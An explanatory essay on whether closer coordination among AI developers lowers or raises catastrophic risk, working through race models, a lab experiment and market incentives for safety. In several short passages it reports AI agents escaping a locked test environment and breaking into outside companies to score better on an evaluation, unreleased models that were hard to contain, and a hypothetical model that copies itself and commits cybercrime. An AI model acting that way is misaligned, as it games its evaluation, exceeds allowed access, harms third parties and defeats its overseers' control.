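# Would closer coordination among AI developers raise or lower the risk of catastrophe?

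## What coordination means here, and why its effect is disputed

AI developers coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another's, by agreement or by shared norms, and so reach an outcome that none could reach alone. A developer is a firm or project that builds advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Some of the people who run these firms want much closer coordination because they see no other way to slow dangerous work. Their critics reply that firms that can easily act together can also do harm together, and that closer coordination might make a catastrophe more likely.

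The argument for coordination begins with competition. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) described how a company that spends less on safety can move faster, which improves its chance of finishing first and worsens everyone else's. The others then have a reason to cut their own safety spending, and all of them can end up building riskier systems than any of them wanted. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that as AI plays a growing part in building its own successors, its progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He called for pacing, which means holding progress to a speed that safety work can match, and he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits with their governments' support.

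Six days after that essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly endorsing the essay. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" between the largest companies govern its safety, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Rowley and Amodei both have a stake in the dispute. Rowley's clients complain that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less, and Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was ahead in the race he wanted to slow. Karpf's own position is harder to dismiss because he agrees with Amodei that an unrestrained race invites the worst outcomes, but still doubts that the industry should police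 itself.

Coordination, the ability to act together, matters to almost every account of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In most of these accounts, many people see the danger and would give something up to avoid it, but nobody can avoid it alone. Better coordination would therefore seem to help in general, but it also speeds up science, industry and war, which brings later dangers closer. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, judges that helping people coordinate is usually good for humanity, assuming that people usually mean well. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research institute Forethought, also expects some coordination tools to do more good than harm, but says this depends on how people build them. *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent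 dynamics*, from AI Impacts, gives a reason for caution about the danger of competition, reporting no known case in which competition that pushed everyone into an unwanted outcome did damage on an existential scale.

### Five activities under one name

People who call for more coordination may have any of five activities in mind, and developers can take up each one without the rest.

Developers can share information about their progress. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Competitors can use that figure to judge roughly how far Anthropic has got, but they cannot learn its methods from it. Developers can also share research, which does pass on methods. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gave the example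 of safety techniques that other companies could adopt once a developer had published them. Publishing such techniques does not commit any company to a particular speed of development.

Merging projects goes further. OpenAI promised in 2018 to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Keeping that promise would end one rivalry but would not constrain any other developer. Developers can also agree on standards or pace while staying separate and secretive. Two companies might run the same safety tests before every release, yet share no research and still compete fully for customers. Askell and colleagues insist that cooperating on safety does not require companies to stop competing.

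The last activity, social cohesion, concerns people more than firms. It is the trust, personal ties, shared beliefs and loyalty that hold a group together, and it can connect employees of different companies even when the companies have agreed to nothing. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of rival developers signed a joint statement asking the US government to help build the means of slowing AI down, while their employers went on competing. Cohesion can also work against a slowdown. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) recounts an argument she had encountered among people worried about AI, that pressing for slower progress would betray friends who build the systems.

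### The harms at issue

Capabilities are what AI systems can do, and capability work extends them. Safety work is the research and precautions that make the systems less likely to cause serious harm. The two compete for money, staff and time, so developing systems faster can make them less safe. A race is a competition in which the reward for being first is large enough that developers accept more risk to get ahead. It may have no end point, since a company can race simply to stay in front. Not every new technology produces a race. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better, because they learn from the leader's spending and mistakes, and that their own argument needs at least a moderate reward for being first.

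A catastrophic outcome is harm on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control, mass death or an irreversible seizure of power. Developers could bring one about in several ways:

- by accident, when a system that people rely on for something critical, such as a power grid, fails to work as its makers intended;
- through loss of control, which Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, define as losing the ability to meaningfully constrain what a highly capable system does;
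- through misuse, when someone turns a working system to a cyberattack or a biological weapon;
- through a seizure of power, in which a few people use AI to take over a state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why AI would make this easier: leaders who can replace soldiers and officials with loyal machines no longer need human supporters.

A small early sign of the second came in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score better on an evaluation.

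The same act of coordination can lower some of these risks and raise others. If the two leading developers merged, they could spend more time on testing, which would make accidents and loss of control less likely. But the merger would also put the strongest systems in fewer hands, which would make it easier to seize power. Judging whether coordination lowers the overall risk requires adding such effects together.

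### Two games that look alike

Much of the disagreement is about what each developer would do if it knew that its rival had stopped. Grace uses two simple games to distinguish the possible answers. In the first, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. A developer that races loses one unit. If only one races, it takes everything the other has, worth ten units. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

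| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| A races | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If A expects B to hold back, A gets 9 by racing and 0 by holding back. If A expects B to race, A gets −1 by racing and −10 by holding back. A does nine units better by racing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore race and get −1, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices where neither party can gain by changing only its own choice.

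In Grace's second game, unlike the first, if anyone races there is a 50% chance that the technology destroys both players' holdings of ten units each. Otherwise, the contest goes on as before. A developer that races alone now has an equal chance of losing or winning ten units, and uses one unit to race, so it can expect −1. If both race, each can expect −6.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
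| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A races | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Now A's best choice depends on B. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and −1 by racing, so A holds back. If B races, A gets −10 by holding back and −6 by racing, so A races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Both players can keep racing only because each expects the other to, even though both would do better if they held back.

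Enough trust makes holding back the better choice in the second game, but no degree of trust does so in the first. Askell and colleagues treat trust as the probability that a developer assigns to its rival holding back, and use it to compare the expected payoffs of each choice. In the second game, A does better by holding back once it is more than 80% sure that B will too. In the first game, A gains nine units by racing even if it is certain that B will hold back. To get out of a prisoner's dilemma like this, the developers have to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty of more than nine units for racing.

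Repeated interaction can weaken the incentive to race, because each rival can punish the other later for racing now. Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may come to resemble a stag hunt. They add that very rapid progress would remove this effect, because if a single advance can settle the contest, there is no later round in which to retaliate.

### Which game the developers are in

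With Grace's payoffs, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of destruction is below 45% and an assurance game if it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither would race whatever the other did, so accurate information alone would keep both from building. Grace invented these payoffs, and the thresholds depend on them. If each player loses a hundred units from destruction instead of ten, making it far worse than defeat by the rival, the lower threshold falls to about 8%.

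*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a fuller model. Two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. The model assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe from racing. The outcome depends most on how bad the states think it would be to lose control. If they are closely matched and don't think it would be very bad, racing is the only stable outcome. If they think it would be worse, the game can become one of trust, and if they think it would be bad enough, both pause voluntarily. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited at present but growing.

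Developers act on what they believe about the risk, so two of them can face the same danger and have different incentives. If, under Grace's original payoffs, one developer puts the chance of destruction at 10% and the other at 50%, the first will race whatever the other does. The second would hold back if its rival did too, but it knows the first will race, so it races as well. Trusting each other more would not stop them racing until their estimates of the risk were closer.

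Scholars of international politics have the same dispute about states. Advocates of racing assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country that stops simply lets its rival win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute those payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing is more dangerous than its advocates allow and that winning may bring less benefit. Katzke and Futerman start from the advocates' own premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that a race makes sense only if this is true, but that a system that powerful is also the kind most likely to provoke an attack by a frightened rival and the most disastrous to lose control of. They conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

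Evidence about companies' preferences is thinner than the confident labels suggest. Axios called the developers' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer if all slow down, while a developer that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both of Grace's tables, since the lone abstainer loses ten units in each. A statement from a leading developer, quoted in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, is more informative. The company expected to slow down or stop for a while if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. If the company meant what it said, it has the preferences of an assurance game. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say this, because it too gains when its rivals stop. Nobody can test the company's word until its rivals' restraint can be verified.

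### What decides whether coordination helps

The effect of coordination depends heavily on who takes part. In one version of Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader pauses out of fear of catastrophe and the laggard races to overtake it, so an agreement among the most careful developers may give the lead to the least careful. American companies and officials worry that China would overtake them this way. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, thinks people give up on coordination too soon. She notes that four of the men leading the race say AI poses a grave danger, and that they are unusually well placed to strike a deal with one another and to approach China's leader.

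The effect also depends on what the parties coordinate on. Companies in a price war would all earn more if they agreed to end it, but their customers would pay higher prices. Askell and colleagues use this case to show that a failure to cooperate can benefit the public. Among AI developers, an agreement to test systems longer helps outsiders, but pooling methods that make systems more powerful may bring the danger sooner for everyone.

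A developer that must be 80% sure that its rival will cooperate will seldom be that sure based on a promise, because it can't see the rival's work. Amodei's plan therefore starts with outside evaluators who have employee-level access to each company and can confirm that it keeps its commitments.

Finally, judging coordination requires comparing it with what would happen otherwise. A private agreement to slow down may look like a large improvement over an unregulated race. The subscribers suing the developers instead compare it with a market in which each company answers for its own conduct, and Karpf compares it with rules written outside the industry. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, but Askell and colleagues think that regulation, liability and customers' demands keep them from racing to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues also note that industries sometimes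 regulate themselves to forestall government regulation, in which case an agreement among developers could deprive the public of a stronger safeguard.

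## Why rivals take more risk than they would choose together

A developer may want to slow down but expect to lose too much by doing so alone. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask why coordination is so hard.

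Askell and colleagues call the obstacle a collective action problem, a term that can cover both of Grace's games. A developer cooperates if it keeps investing an acceptable amount in safety, and defects if it doesn't. To cooperate, it has to pay for data, testing and research, and sometimes give up the revenue from a product it decides is too dangerous to build. A developer certain of finishing first would still pay for some safety, because customers, courts and regulators would punish it for carelessness. A close rival weakens that incentive, because precautions also take time.

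Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make a developer likelier to cooperate:

- high trust: it is more confident that others will cooperate;
- shared upside: it expects more from mutual cooperation;
- low exposure: it loses less if it cooperates and others don't;
- low advantage: it gains less by exploiting others' cooperation;
- shared downside: it expects a worse result if nobody cooperates.

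The factors come from a comparison of expected values. Let p be the developer's confidence that its rival will cooperate. Let a be its payoff when both cooperate, b when it cooperates alone, c when it alone defects, and d when both defect. It cooperates if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

In Grace's second game a is 0, b is −10, c is −1 and d is −6, which is why a developer had to be more than 80% sure of its rival. Raising either a or b by three, or lowering either c or d by three, cuts the required confidence to 50%. A fine for releasing an untested model would lower c, for example, and better evidence about the danger would lower d. Trust can also grow or collapse, because a developer that visibly trusts its rival more or less gives the rival a reason to do the same.

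Fudenberg and Koh show how much trust matters when the danger is high enough that each of two firms would stop for good if it knew the other would. Each suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. If that suspicion is strong, both race until disaster strikes. When trust is middling, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on which they expect. When trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop will almost never race forever.

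### Two firms and a shared disaster

Real developers can slow down, watch what a rival does and speed up again, whereas those in a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman choose only once between caution and recklessness. Prompted by Amodei's essay, Fudenberg and Koh asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) whether two firms that have this freedom and care only about profit could hold themselves to a safe pace without government intervention.

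At every moment each firm picks a development speed between 0, which means pausing, and 1, which means racing. A firm's capability, A₁ or A₂, is the sum of its past speeds. The frontier, A, is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold, X, stands for how far institutions and research on controlling AI have advanced. It rises at a fixed speed g, somewhere between 0 and 1, which the firms cannot change. The distance D = A − X is how far the frontier has outrun safety, and the risk of disaster depends on it:

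λ(D) = 0 if D is zero or less,

λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D is more than zero.

Here λ is the hazard, the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes. It is zero while the frontier stays at or below the threshold. Crossing the threshold can add a sudden jump in risk, λ₀, and a further part, φ(D), can grow with the distance past it. If developers pause above the threshold, the risk continues until safety catches up, because the dangerous systems already exist.

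Until disaster strikes, firm 1 earns profits at the rate

π₁ = exp(αA₁ − βA₂), with α greater than β and both above zero.

Its own capability raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at the smaller rate β. If both advance together, both earn more. Each firm wants to maximize its expected profits over all future time:

V₁ = ∫ e^(−rt − Λₜ) π₁ dt.

The discount rate r makes later profits count for less, and Λₜ, the hazard accumulated by time t, reduces them by the chance that disaster has already struck. Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the firms consider no other harm from it.

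Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behavior. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then advance along it at speed g. If they are somewhat above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that is behind always races to catch up, and the leader responds in whatever way is most profitable, which may mean slowing down to let the other draw level.

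Which pattern can last depends on the effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would cause the same loss from racing from the threshold as the actual hazard, which may rise. The last column of the table uses illustrative values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples: α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½.

| Effective hazard | Which profile is an equilibrium | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
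| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

Both cutoffs come from comparing the extra growth from racing with the hazard. When two firms race together instead of pacing together, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they face the hazard. Both prefer racing if the hazard is smaller than the extra growth. If a firm's rival will race regardless, the rival's progress slows the firm's profit growth by the same amount whether or not the firm races. β therefore drops out, and racing adds (1 − g)α to the firm's growth. Because this gain is larger, the firm will keep racing at hazards that the two firms would avoid if they chose together.

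The example shows that even a small gain from racing can keep firms from pacing. With an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.400 and racing 0.345 for each unit of profit that two evenly matched firms are earning at the threshold, so both would rather pace. Now suppose one firm has a slight lead and its rival will race regardless. The leader gets 0.340 if it slows until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, but 0.345 if it races from the start. It therefore races, and both firms end up with a result that neither prefers.

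In this middle range, the firms can hold each other to the slower pace by threatening to race. Each keeps to that pace until either one races, after which both race forever. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, the leader has reason to slow down even if it expects nothing in return. A leader at the threshold sets the frontier by itself, so slowing down creates a period with no risk, though it also shrinks the leader's lead. At this level of hazard, the safe period is worth more to the leader than the lead it loses, even if the rival keeps racing. Selfish firms can therefore restrain themselves, because disaster would destroy their own future profits. A firm that is level with a racing rival can't create a safe period by slowing down, because the rival would push the frontier forward anyway.

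Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so better coordination between them would not slow them down. The rest of society could still want them to slow down, because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about any of society's losses would find restraint easier to sustain.

Even firms in the upper ranges may be too late to show restraint. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, a pause means a long wait without growth, during which the firms remain exposed to disaster. Under the pacing profile, they therefore keep racing. Restraint has to begin before capabilities are far ahead of safety.

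### Why faster safety research doesn't end the race

Faster safety research helps by raising the threshold more quickly. A firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up less growth, and racing sustains itself over a narrower range of hazards. But racing also becomes less dangerous, because the frontier pulls away from the threshold more slowly, so a firm deciding whether to race faces both a smaller reward and a smaller risk.

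Suppose the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it. As g approaches 1, the advantage and the danger of racing shrink at the same rate, so bringing g close to 1 is not enough by itself to make the danger outweigh the advantage. With the profit figures above and g = ½, racing remains an equilibrium as long as the hazard rises by less than about 7.4 per unit of distance. That limit falls toward 4 as g approaches 1. If the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit, racing remains an equilibrium however close safety research comes to matching the firms' top speed.

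This result depends on risk building up gradually. If crossing the threshold immediately brought a constant hazard of 0.9, racing would stop being an equilibrium once g passed 0.55. Nobody knows which description fits AI better. A developer that thinks it can go slightly past the threshold at almost no risk has more reason to keep racing than one that expects the risk to jump as soon as it crosses.

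Whether high risk leads to restraint also depends on how much the runner-up gets. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner takes nearly the whole prize, and greater danger doesn't deter anyone. A firm that expects its rival to race faces the shared damage whether or not it races too, so it competes for the prize even at an expected loss. Greater damage only widens the range of conditions in which firms race at an expected loss.

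In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning as long as there is no disaster, so a leader that slows down still has a business to protect. This is closer to the present market, where several developers sell competing models. The model would fit much less well if the first company to build superintelligence could shut the others out. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the first company could do this. The answer matters a good deal because a developer that expects second place to be worthless has little reason to hold back.

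### Models that rivals cannot see

So far, each firm has seen immediately how fast the other is moving. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays inside the company for a fixed time, L, before release. Rivals see nothing until then, and both profits and risk depend only on released models. A firm that breaks a mutual slowdown can now race unobserved for time L and build a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival may start racing when it finds out, but by then the lead is permanent.

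The firms can sustain pacing at every lag if the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, and at no lag if it is below the lower cutoff. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough.

With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other figures unchanged, the firms fall in that middle range. Keeping to the slower pace is worth 0.400. Breaking away is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately, rising towards 0.417 as the rival takes longer to notice. The two choices are worth the same when that delay is about 0.6 of the time a racing firm needs to advance by one unit of capability, and with any longer delay a firm does better by breaking away.

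*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than anything they sell and have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Employees and outside researchers were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That might protect the public from misuse of a released model, but rivals would go longer without being able to tell whether a company was still keeping to a slower pace.

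Companies reveal some of what their unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Such announcements give rivals some idea of a company's capabilities, but the company chooses when to make them.

Real hidden models also differ from those in the extension, which earn nothing and endanger nobody before release. Developers already use their own models to write code and do research, so a secret lead can help produce a larger one, which makes cheating more tempting than Fudenberg and Koh calculate. Unreleased models have also caused harm. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to them, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson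 told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release. The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan could report that progress for them. The reports would in effect shorten the lag, since a rival would learn of a breach while it was still small.

### How people behaved in an experimental race

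These models describe firms that calculate correctly and expect others to do the same. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and asked each to run a company in a technological race against one other participant.

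In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each earned 1 unit of experimental money if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from then on. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

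Players who chose unsafe development risked a setback that would wipe out their earnings from the race, but only if they won or tied. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 90% maximum, a player who won or tied after choosing unsafe development in half the rounds had a 45% chance of losing those earnings.

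Under the rules, two players in the high-risk groups who always played unsafe could expect to earn much less than two who always played safe. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, the safe players would get 59 units each. The unsafe players could expect about 27 each under the 60% maximum and about 7 under the 90% maximum. They would do slightly better than the safe pair only under the 10% maximum, with about 61 each.

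Participants still often chose unsafe development. In the main analysis of 338 people and 2,888 decisions from the second round onward, they chose it 64% of the time under the 10% maximum and 56% of the time under both the 60% and the 90% maximum. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the hypotheses that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would predict their choices, but the data supported neither. The researchers added the 10% group only after seeing that behavior differed from their predictions.

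They then explored what did predict unsafe choices. The clearest pattern was that the odds of a participant playing unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. This fits the argument in *Against racing to AGI* that a country which races makes its opponent more likely to race. It also fits the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other firm to do.

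The evidence about falling behind is weaker, although it comes first in the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, participants who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development. This result was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each participant's first move, and then only narrowly. Among participants who had just played unsafe while their rival played safe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again. Fear of falling behind is therefore one plausible source of risk, but a developer that
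got ahead by cutting corners may also continue to do so.

These patterns came from searching the data after the registered tests had failed, so they need to be confirmed in a new experiment. They also don't show that one participant's unsafe choice caused the other's. Each choice depended on everything that had happened in earlier rounds, so an aggressive pair may have made unsafe choices on both sides without either move causing the next. And because every participant had a rival, the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

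In the experiment, a reckless winner put only its own money at risk. In an AI catastrophe, careful developers would also suffer for a reckless one's choices. This could make people more cautious, because the loser's system might ruin even the winner of a race, or less cautious, because their own restraint would no longer protect them. The participants also were not companies, which have boards, lawyers, engineers and years to learn what a rival will do. The experiment best supports the modest claim that people will match a rival's risky move even when both players would end up much better off being cautious.

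### Whether competition already rewards safety

A defender of competition can reply that careless companies lose business. Economists who study product safety generally accept that customers will pay less for a product they can recognize as dangerous, or buy from someone else. The maker also loses its reputation and may have to pay damages. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a developer that expects to deal with the same customers for years should take these losses into account. On this view, competition improves safety, and an agreement among competitors could remove that incentive.

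*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the argument a formal basis. Tsoy considers one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancellations damages the agency's reputation. An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and can take business from the others. Competition therefore generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated to maximize their combined profits.

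The company that supplies the model has a weaker incentive to invest in safety and may invest too little. It doesn't bear the cost of accidents directly, and the fees agencies pay it cover only part of what its safety work is worth to them. Frontier developers are suppliers in this sense when they sell to other businesses. Tsoy also limits the analysis to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

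Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that people rated a deliberately more sycophantic model slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary version. The differences were very small, but they suggest that a company would not gain customers by making its model more sycophantic.

People will also pay for privacy. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports an experiment in which users chose between hypothetical subscription plans. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers from reading their conversations, but only $2.97 to keep those conversations out of a model's training data.

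In both cases the people who would pay for the improvement would also benefit from it, but a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the developer responsible. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) separates accidents that hurt a firm's customers from accidents that hurt third parties, and concludes that market pressure does much more to prevent accidents that hurt customers. One of its examples of an accident that hurts third parties is an AI model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes. OpenAI's escaped agents came close to this, and a customer choosing a chatbot had no particular reason to pay OpenAI extra to prevent it.

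Customers also have to know which product is safer. Askell and colleagues point out that few buyers could judge this for a complex AI system, and that even its developer may struggle to predict how it will fail. Buyers can learn from small, frequent accidents, but they would learn too late if the first accident were irreversible.

Tougher competition does not always make firms more careful, even when their customers are the ones at risk. When products are close substitutes, firms can win business from one another by being safer, and may spend more on safety than is efficient. But safety research is largely an upfront cost, which each firm recovers from its own sales. When more firms split the market, each sells less and has less reason to do the research.

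The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that the high fixed costs of general-purpose AI and its low cost per additional user were likely to discourage spending on safety. It also said that the threat to a company's reputation might prove stronger over time. Direct studies of safety spending in the AI market were lacking, so the dispute rested mainly on theory and evidence from other industries.

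Courts can make developers pay for harm to outsiders, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Beyond that point, greater damage costs it nothing extra, so it has too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. Studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of this effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* nonetheless finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment, even when the danger is existential. In that case, the liability has to cost the developer something before the disaster, since nobody could collect afterwards.

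Compulsory insurance is one way to make developers pay for the risks they take before any harm occurs. An insurer that can tell how careful developers are can charge careless ones more each year. But Askell and colleagues warn that the largest harms may exceed what any insurer could cover, in which case premiums would reflect only part of the danger.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model already face the heaviest penalty a market can impose, the loss of all future profit. They still race below the lower cutoff, and an agreement designed to serve their joint profits would allow them to race there.

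## When developers know how far their rivals have got

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it easier to keep to a slower pace when each can see the other's hidden progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal model of an AI race, suggests the opposite. It found that disaster becomes more likely as competing teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute first issued it as a technical report, and a journal published it in 2016. Ten years later, Roussel and colleagues still cited it for the claim that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely. That claim is broader than the result, which depends on how hostile the rivals are and how much a small lead is worth.

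### Three states of knowledge

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

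The size of μ determines how much a team can gain by giving up precautions. A team that gives up all of them gains as much as it would by moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top if μ is 1, and half as much if μ is 2.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad the team thinks it would be for a rival to succeed first. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

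Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium in three situations. In the first, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen safety s and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the cut gains it εse/μ. The cut also makes the team's own system more likely to fail by ε. That matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the cut costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

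se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

In the second situation, each team knows only its own capability. It then chooses

s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)),

again up to a maximum of 1, so stronger teams are more careful. A weak team will probably lose, and its precautions matter only if it wins, so it gives up little by cutting them. Stronger teams then have to cut some of their own to stay ahead.

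In the third situation, everyone knows everyone's capability, and only the gap Δ between the two strongest teams matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its system would then work with probability s − Δ, so winning is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity. These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the runner-up to overtake. With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 if enmity is 1 and 0.4 if enmity is 0.5.

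The table gives the overall risk of disaster for two teams when μ is 1.

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. At the highest level of enmity, teams without this information choose a safety level of one half. When each team knows its own capability, only a team at the very top of the capability range chooses a level that high, and the winner's average safety level falls to one third.

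However, developers can't avoid knowing about their own progress. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that teams were close to complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. A company that has built a powerful model and tested it internally knows far more. It can choose only whether to tell its rivals, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. In this example, disclosure makes no difference at the highest level of enmity and reduces the risk at the lower levels.

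Disclosure can also raise the risk when capability matters more. If μ is 2 and enmity is 1, the risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when all capabilities are public. At an enmity of 0.5, the figures are 19% and 23%. Disclosure still helps only when enmity is low. At an enmity of 0.1, it cuts the risk from 10% to 5%.

The reason is that the two situations are dangerous in different circumstances. When teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner must be a weak team, which can win only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless if the runner-up is close behind, however strong both are. As μ grows, a field of only weak teams becomes unlikely sooner than a close race between the top two.

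### What lower enmity adds

Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk, if there is any, whatever the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

Lowering enmity reduces the risk much more when capabilities are public. In the table, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.1 cuts the risk from 67% to 10% if every team knows all capabilities, but only to 39% if each knows only its own. With private knowledge, the risk falls no lower than 33% even as enmity approaches zero. A weak team expects its own precautions to make little difference, so it takes risks even if it hardly minds losing, and stronger teams respond by taking risks too.

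The kind of trust that lowers enmity is confidence that a rival would use a powerful system well. Askell and colleagues use "trust" to mean the expectation that a rival will hold back. A developer could have the first kind of trust without the second if it thought a competitor would use superintelligence decently but still expected that competitor to race for it.

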